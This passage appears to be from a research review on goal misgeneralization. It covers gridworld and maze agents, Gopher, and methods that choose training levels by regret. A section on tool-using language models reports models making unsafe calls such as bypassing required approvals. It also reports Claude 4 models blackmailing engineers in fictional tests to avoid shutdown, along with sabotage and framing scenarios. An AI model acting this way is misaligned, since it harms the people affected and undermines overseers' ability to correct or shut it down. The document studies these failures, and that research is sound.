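Shah and colleagues measured a condition more directly in Tree Gridworld, where the agent earns +1 for each tree it chops and learns continuously. The 10 by 10 grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones appear faster when more are standing. By the paper's formula, a new tree appears about every 12 steps when one is left and about once in a million steps when none are. The agent should therefore chop less when trees are scarce. At first it was not skilled enough to make them scarce, so chopping faster always earned it more reward.

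At several stages of learning, the team tested the agent with each number of trees from one to ten. They scored its "affinity" for trees, where 0 means it chops about as many as a random agent and 1 means as many as a greedy one. Around the time its reward first peaked, the agent still pursued trees when only one to three remained, and cleared every tree from most copies of the grid. After a long period with almost no reward, its affinity at one to three trees fell to nearly zero. Eventually its affinity was near zero at one to six trees and rose sharply starting at seven.

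A goal that changes with the number of trees and a fixed goal explain this behavior equally well. An agent that always wants to chop as many trees as possible over the long run should wait until there are plenty. A similar curve of the shield agents' preference for shields at each number of monsters would show how much of the condition they had learned, but not whether their goal changed or only the usefulness of shields.

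### Spare keys

In Keys and Chests, a key is useful only if there is a chest left for it to open. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward.

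Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to pursue keys it already had, so this one may instead have learned to pursue anything that looks like a key. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

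Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest writing the proxy goal as a fixed weighting that gives a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. In their version of the game, an episode with more keys than chests ends when the agent opens the last chest, so an agent that values keys should collect them before then. As in the cheese maze, a ten-step delay reduces a prize's value by only about 1%, so an agent that valued a key at just over a hundredth of a chest would still make a ten-step detour to get a key. An agent could therefore collect every key even if its fixed weight on keys were very small.

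If the agent had learned part of the condition, it would pursue keys less once it had enough for the remaining chests. An agent with fixed weights would also pursue them somewhat less, because a spare key doesn't give access to another chest. The predictions differ once the agent already has spare keys. With fixed weights, a sixth spare key is worth as much as a second, so the agent should go equally far for either. If its interest falls as the surplus grows, it is either responding to how many keys it needs or valuing each extra key less. Neither team reported this comparison.

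Training on levels with spare keys can teach the condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a mix of levels, some with three keys and ten chests and others with ten keys and three chests. Under standard training, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels had spare keys. The team also tried a method that trains more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Its most flexible version worked at every nonzero share of spare-key levels they tested when a program calculated the best score exactly. When that version estimated the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than standard training. Agents rarely score well by chance when chests are scarce, so their shortfall on those levels looked smaller than it was.

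### "What's 6?"

The language model Gopher dropped a condition that it had to infer from examples in its prompt. The prompt describes a computer that asks for the values of any unknown variables and gives the answer once it knows them all, then shows ten worked dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user replied "6".

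| Unknowns | Questions it should ask | Questions if it copied the examples exactly | Questions Gopher typically asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher had therefore learned most of the condition. A fixed value for each question would also lead Gopher to ask an unnecessary second question when there is one unknown, so it doesn't fit this pattern. A fixed objective that fits has to be more specific, such as "ask at least once, then answer when possible".

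On the binding reading, the cue is the position in the dialogue. The first reply in every example is a question, so Gopher asks a question first and only then checks for unknowns. This is the same rule in different words, so the four rows fit both descriptions equally well. It may be simpler to say that Gopher partly copied the form of its examples, although Shah and colleagues' definition of having a goal requires only that the behaviour fit that goal.

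### A doubtful case

InstructGPT may also have dropped a condition when it gave advice on shoplifting, since its makers wanted it to be informative except when an answer would be harmful. GPT-3, an older model, only produced more questions in response to the same request. Shah and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so it could do well by always being informative.

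They doubt the case because the raters were instructed to put helpfulness first. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some raters preferring harmful answers and others rejecting them.

The feedback supported the missing condition only if most raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If they were evenly split, training gave no consistent signal for the condition, so the case lacks the correct feedback that goal misgeneralization requires. A single answer also can't show whether the model had partly learned the condition.

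### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

More recent language models often refuse harmful requests in conversation but carry them out when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 384 harmful requests each, first in plain chat and then with tools for tasks such as transferring money or retrieving patient records. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as bypassing a required approval.

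The models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. When they received the refused requests again with tools, they made unsafe calls in 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it used a tool for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also name specific tools, so access to tools is not the only difference between the two conditions.

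In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, attribute a similar failure to gaps in training. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers report that the great majority of the models' safety training consisted of chat without tools. They think the models fell back on expectations from their original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. They also considered whether later training had rewarded the misbehaviour by mistake, but the misbehaviour became less common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that it had not.

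These failures have the same kind of cause as the shield case, since the chat format hardly varied in safety training. But the shield agents partly dropped a condition they should have learned, while the language models in effect added one, because they should have avoided harm everywhere but did so less reliably outside chat. One could also say the models learned to help unless a request is harmful, then dropped that exception when they had tools.

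On either description, a fixed weighting of helpfulness against harm doesn't explain the difference well. Making an illegal transfer does at least as much harm as explaining how to make one, so that weighting should produce at least as many refusals with tools. The difference therefore supports the binding reading more than the gridworld results do. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so changing a single cue affected its behaviour. A fixed objective of writing refusals could still explain Gupta and colleagues' results, because it would not restrict tool calls.

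However, safety training on chats can also improve a model's behaviour as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%, while examples with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas worked just as well, even though the chats involved no tool use. In another experiment, adding descriptions of unneeded tools to chat training also improved behaviour on the tests.

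Training on written refusals has had mixed effects in other models. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), it reduced harmful tool use in three combinations of model and training recipe, while the models still made 95% to 99% of their harmless calls. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it made only about 81% of its harmless ones. Training directly on actions may be more dependable. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that the effects of safety training in multi-step tool tasks persisted through later training for helpfulness.

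Training may not cover enough situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. In follow-up work, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but found concerning behaviour in a broader range of simulated deployments.

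## Whether training history predicts the learned goal

Researchers proposed most explanations so far after seeing an agent pursue the wrong goal. An explanation would be more useful if it let them predict the wrong goal from an agent's training, before the agent meets a new situation.

Brown and Young made the most direct attempt to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained 298 maze agents on various sequences of tasks and built a model that predicts what an agent will pursue from its training sequence alone.

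### Agents with one or two targets

The mazes were 8 by 8 grids in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and its target started on random free squares. Each training target, such as a red cross, had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on a single target, while others trained on one target and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object the agent was not supposed to seek.

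For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They gave each agent one pair at a time and recorded how often it reached the first object, the second, or neither.

They summarised the results with Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Each object $A$ gets a single score $V_A$ for each agent, and the agent should choose $A$ over $B$ with probability

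$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means a 64% chance. Reaching neither object counts as a competitor with a score of zero.

Brown and Young tested whether one score per object is enough by fitting each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and predicting the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

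Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching them.

### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young call their predictive model latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

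1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others.
2. Give the object the value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The list $w$ holds the ten numbers that training changes. The table $S$ is the same for every agent and sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features.
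3. Turn the value of the training target into a probability that the agent pursues it, $\Pi = 1/(1+e^{-v})$.
4. Simulate training by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each of which raises $\Pi + \tau h(\Pi)$. Here $h$ is the entropy, which is largest when $\Pi$ is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely single-minded. If there is a second stage, start it with the $w$ from the end of the first.
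5. For a test with objects $a$ and $b$, predict the three outcomes with probabilities proportional to $e^{v_a}$, $e^{v_b}$ and 1, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

A computer then adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ until the predictions match the agents' behaviour as closely as possible. These are 57 numbers in total, all shared by the 298 agents.

If a stage has no distractor and runs to completion, it changes $w$ to

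$$w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi.$$

The numerator is the gap between the target's current value and $1/\tau$, the value at which training stops changing anything. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which puts $1/\tau$ at 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent pursues its target 81% of the time.

This formula explains why early goals persist. The second stage raises the value of the new target but has no reason to lower the value of the old one. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, it gives the following results:

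| Training | Value of red cross | Value of blue diamond | Red cross's share of choices between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1.43 | −1.80 | 96% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1.43 | 1.17 | 57% |

Both agents would do equally well in training on the red cross, but they would behave very differently when both objects were present.

An early goal can also make a later one harder to learn. If an agent has already learned to seek red diamonds, a red cross starts with a fairly high value because it is red. The gap is smaller, so $w$ moves only about half as far as it would in an untrained agent, and the agent learns less about crosses. Brown and Young saw this in their agents too. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

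### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. They also tried simpler versions of the model. The last column below shows the error when they fitted each model only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted agents with two.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
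| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Again leaving out near-ties, the full model picked the agent's favourite in 87.71% of pairs, compared with 77.28% for the model that used only the last stage. So the agent's earlier training matters a good deal, but the order of the stages adds little. The last column is the most impressive result, because the model's training data included no agents that changed targets.

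### What stable preferences say about the two readings

An agent whose choices fit one set of scores behaves as if it had a stable order of preference. This favours the fixed-objective reading, although the objective has to assign value to more than one target, such as both blue diamonds and red crosses.

However, the test could easily have missed a goal selector. Brown and Young pooled each agent's choices over many random mazes, and their appendices don't break the choices down by layout or distance. An agent that always went to whichever of two objects was nearer in a straight line would choose each about half the time over many mazes, and two equal Elo scores would predict that rate perfectly.

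The cheese-maze agent could also have passed this test. It reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes where it had a choice, which is equivalent to the cheese leading every other outcome by about 160 Elo points. That score would not show how strongly the cheese's position influenced the result.

Fixed values may leave something out. Even when Brown and Young fitted a separate value for every object and every agent, the error was still 0.092. With 100 runs per pair, chance alone would produce an error of only about 0.01. But the missing factor needn't be a goal selector, since agents getting stuck in some mazes could also cause a poor fit.

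They tested one narrow kind of context-dependence, in which the value of one feature depends on another, as when an agent wants red objects only if they are crosses. Adding such combinations to a model without spillover between features reduced the error from 0.177 to 0.161. Adding spillover instead reduced it to 0.151 with fewer parameters. The results therefore gave little evidence that the agents needed special rules for combinations.

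The same method could test the binding reading more directly if $\phi$ also described an object's position, such as its straight-line distance from a corner. $\phi$ would need to include path length too, because a fixed utility can depend on it. If position still improved the predictions for new agents, training history would predict a link between context and goal as well as a list of preferences.

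### A yellow gem or a red line

Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence, so they couldn't tell how much chance affected an agent's preferences. Experiments on another maze agent suggest that this effect can be large.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This suggests that the agent had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

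*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. This made the line invisible in about half of a sample of 100 levels, and the gem invisible in about 20%. If the two disappear independently, an agent that has no preference and goes to whichever it can see would choose the gem about 65% of the time. The 89% still suggests a preference for the gem, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if both objects were always visible.

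Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stay visible after shrinking. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem.

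The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of the first two. Nothing in training favours one over the other. On a black background, the choice has these consequences:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
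|---|---|---|---|
| Red | visible | invisible | visible |
| Green | invisible | visible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel chooses the gem over the red line because it can't see the red line. It would seem to prefer colour to shape, but if it faced a green line and a red gem, it would seem to prefer shape to colour.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

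Much about the agents' preferences remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which is visible only in the red channel. When they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, some pursued the line and others the gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so reliance on that channel can't account for the split, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

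For the agents that the channels do explain, the error is in how they recognise the target. Such an agent may be pursuing the line as well as its detector allows, so it would be misleading to say it has the wrong objective. It also looks for the same thing in every maze, so it isn't linking the wrong goal to a context. Describing its objective as "reach whatever is bright in the green channel" hides the fact that its detector needs fixing. Training with lines of several colours should help such an agent, but more varied layouts should not.

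These results also show a limit on what training history can predict. The 100 agents had the same type of training and nearly all became competent, but they pursued different goals when the line was green. A developer who knew everything about the training procedure except the seed could at best have predicted what proportion of agents would pursue each goal.

### Simple policies first

Training history also includes the order in which an agent learns different policies while training on a single task. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a grid where an agent had to reach cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest.

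The agent went through three phases. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the third phase. It learned to head for the corner first even though most episodes penalised this.

Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a theory of an idealised learner that balances performance against simplicity. Let $G$ be a policy's regret, which is how far its average return falls short of the best possible. Let $\lambda$ be its complexity, which is low if many similar settings of the network's weights work about equally well. After $n$ episodes, the learner roughly favours the policy with the smallest value of

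$$nG + \lambda \ln n.$$

The first term grows faster than the second, so a simple policy with high regret can be favored early on, but a more complex policy with lower regret eventually replaces it.

This is one reason rare distinguishing levels fail to correct a goal. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 by going to the corner, but only in distinguishing levels, and that going to the cheese is more complex by 10 units of $\lambda$. If 10% of levels are distinguishing, the learner switches to the cheese after about 1,500 episodes. At 1% it needs about 20,000, and at 0.1% about 250,000. The numbers are invented, but in this example the correction takes more than ten times as many episodes when distinguishing levels are ten times rarer.

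Real training doesn't follow this idealised process exactly, but in the experiment regret fell and measured complexity rose sharply at the phase changes, as the theory predicts. The sequence also gives some support to the guess that the cheese-maze network first learned to go to the top right, and that its training ended before it unlearned this.

### Choosing levels by regret

If the trouble is that useful levels are rare, a training program could look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested programs that choose levels by regret. For a policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, the regret is

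$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return on the intended objective. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. The alternative, called minimax expected regret, looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

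Here $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels that an adversary may choose freely. If one level in a hundred is distinguishing, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. The adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, so the loss could be as high as 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return on any mix of the available levels, including whichever mix it meets after training. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret, or shortfall from the best return, is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix.

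Real programs only approximate the adversary. The simpler of the two main programs stores 4,096 levels on which the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them. The other also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the changed levels if the agent does badly on them. To measure regret, both need the best possible return on each level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated from the agent's best past result on that level.

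The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three tasks. In one of them, "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.

| Task | Share at which standard training succeeds | Training on levels chosen by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | every version succeeds at 1% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | most versions do better than standard training below 1% |
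| Keys and Chests | about 10% | the best version succeeds at 0.001%, but one does worse than standard training |

The best version, which edited levels and had access to the exact maximum return, succeeded in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. It worked by finding the few useful levels and filling its store with variations on them.

If the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, these edits couldn't create any, and the agents misgeneralized. Edits that could also move the cheese or change the number of keys solved the problem even when the original mix had no such levels. The method therefore depends on being able to generate the right kind of level and give the correct reward in it.

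Training on the levels where the agent scores lowest failed badly. For most mixes of the corner task, about 80% of the stored levels had cheese that the agent couldn't reach, so it learned almost nothing. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy can do better on it, so a program that correctly measures regret ignores such levels.

In the dish task, the learned goal also depended on how easily the agent could recognize each object. The agent's observations included six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn about. With only one copy of each, standard training was fairly resistant to the proxy goal, even when few levels distinguished it from the intended goal.

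### Why rare levels fail to correct the goal

On the fixed-objective reading, the agent has to replace one objective with another, and rare distinguishing levels provide little incentive to do so. More training should help, because the small losses add up. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents with standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still misgeneralized after 1,500 million steps.

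This reading also predicts that the correction should apply everywhere. Once an agent has learned that the cheese is its goal, it should pursue the cheese even in places where it has never found any.

On the binding reading, a rare level may teach the agent only an exception. It learns to go to the cheese in situations like that one and keeps going to the corner in others. The agent should then succeed at first only in situations similar to the rare levels, and in more situations as training covers more of them.

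The evidence is mixed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped success by cheese position, agents with more distinguishing levels in training generally succeeded at more positions, but some maps still had gaps. This looks like the patchy success that the binding reading predicts. A fixed utility could also produce some of this pattern if the cheese gradually gains value relative to the corner and the agent weighs both against distance. The maps also show only one agent for each type of training.

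Two other results suggest that a correction can extend beyond the situations in which it was learned. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese only within a block around the corner, choosing training levels by regret sometimes improved the agents' performance in tests with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents that had learned only a local exception should have improved little in those tests.

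A more direct test would put all the rare cheese positions in one part of the maze, such as the bottom left, and gradually make those levels more common. Researchers would then test the agent with cheese elsewhere, keeping path lengths equal. The fixed-objective reading predicts that success will spread across the maze, while the binding reading predicts that it will stay mostly near the bottom left.

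If corrections spread from one kind of situation to others, developers can reasonably go by the total share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. If corrections stay local, developers need to count these levels separately for each kind of situation. A total of 10% divided equally among 20 kinds gives each only 0.5%, and an agent could still pursue the wrong goal in any of them.
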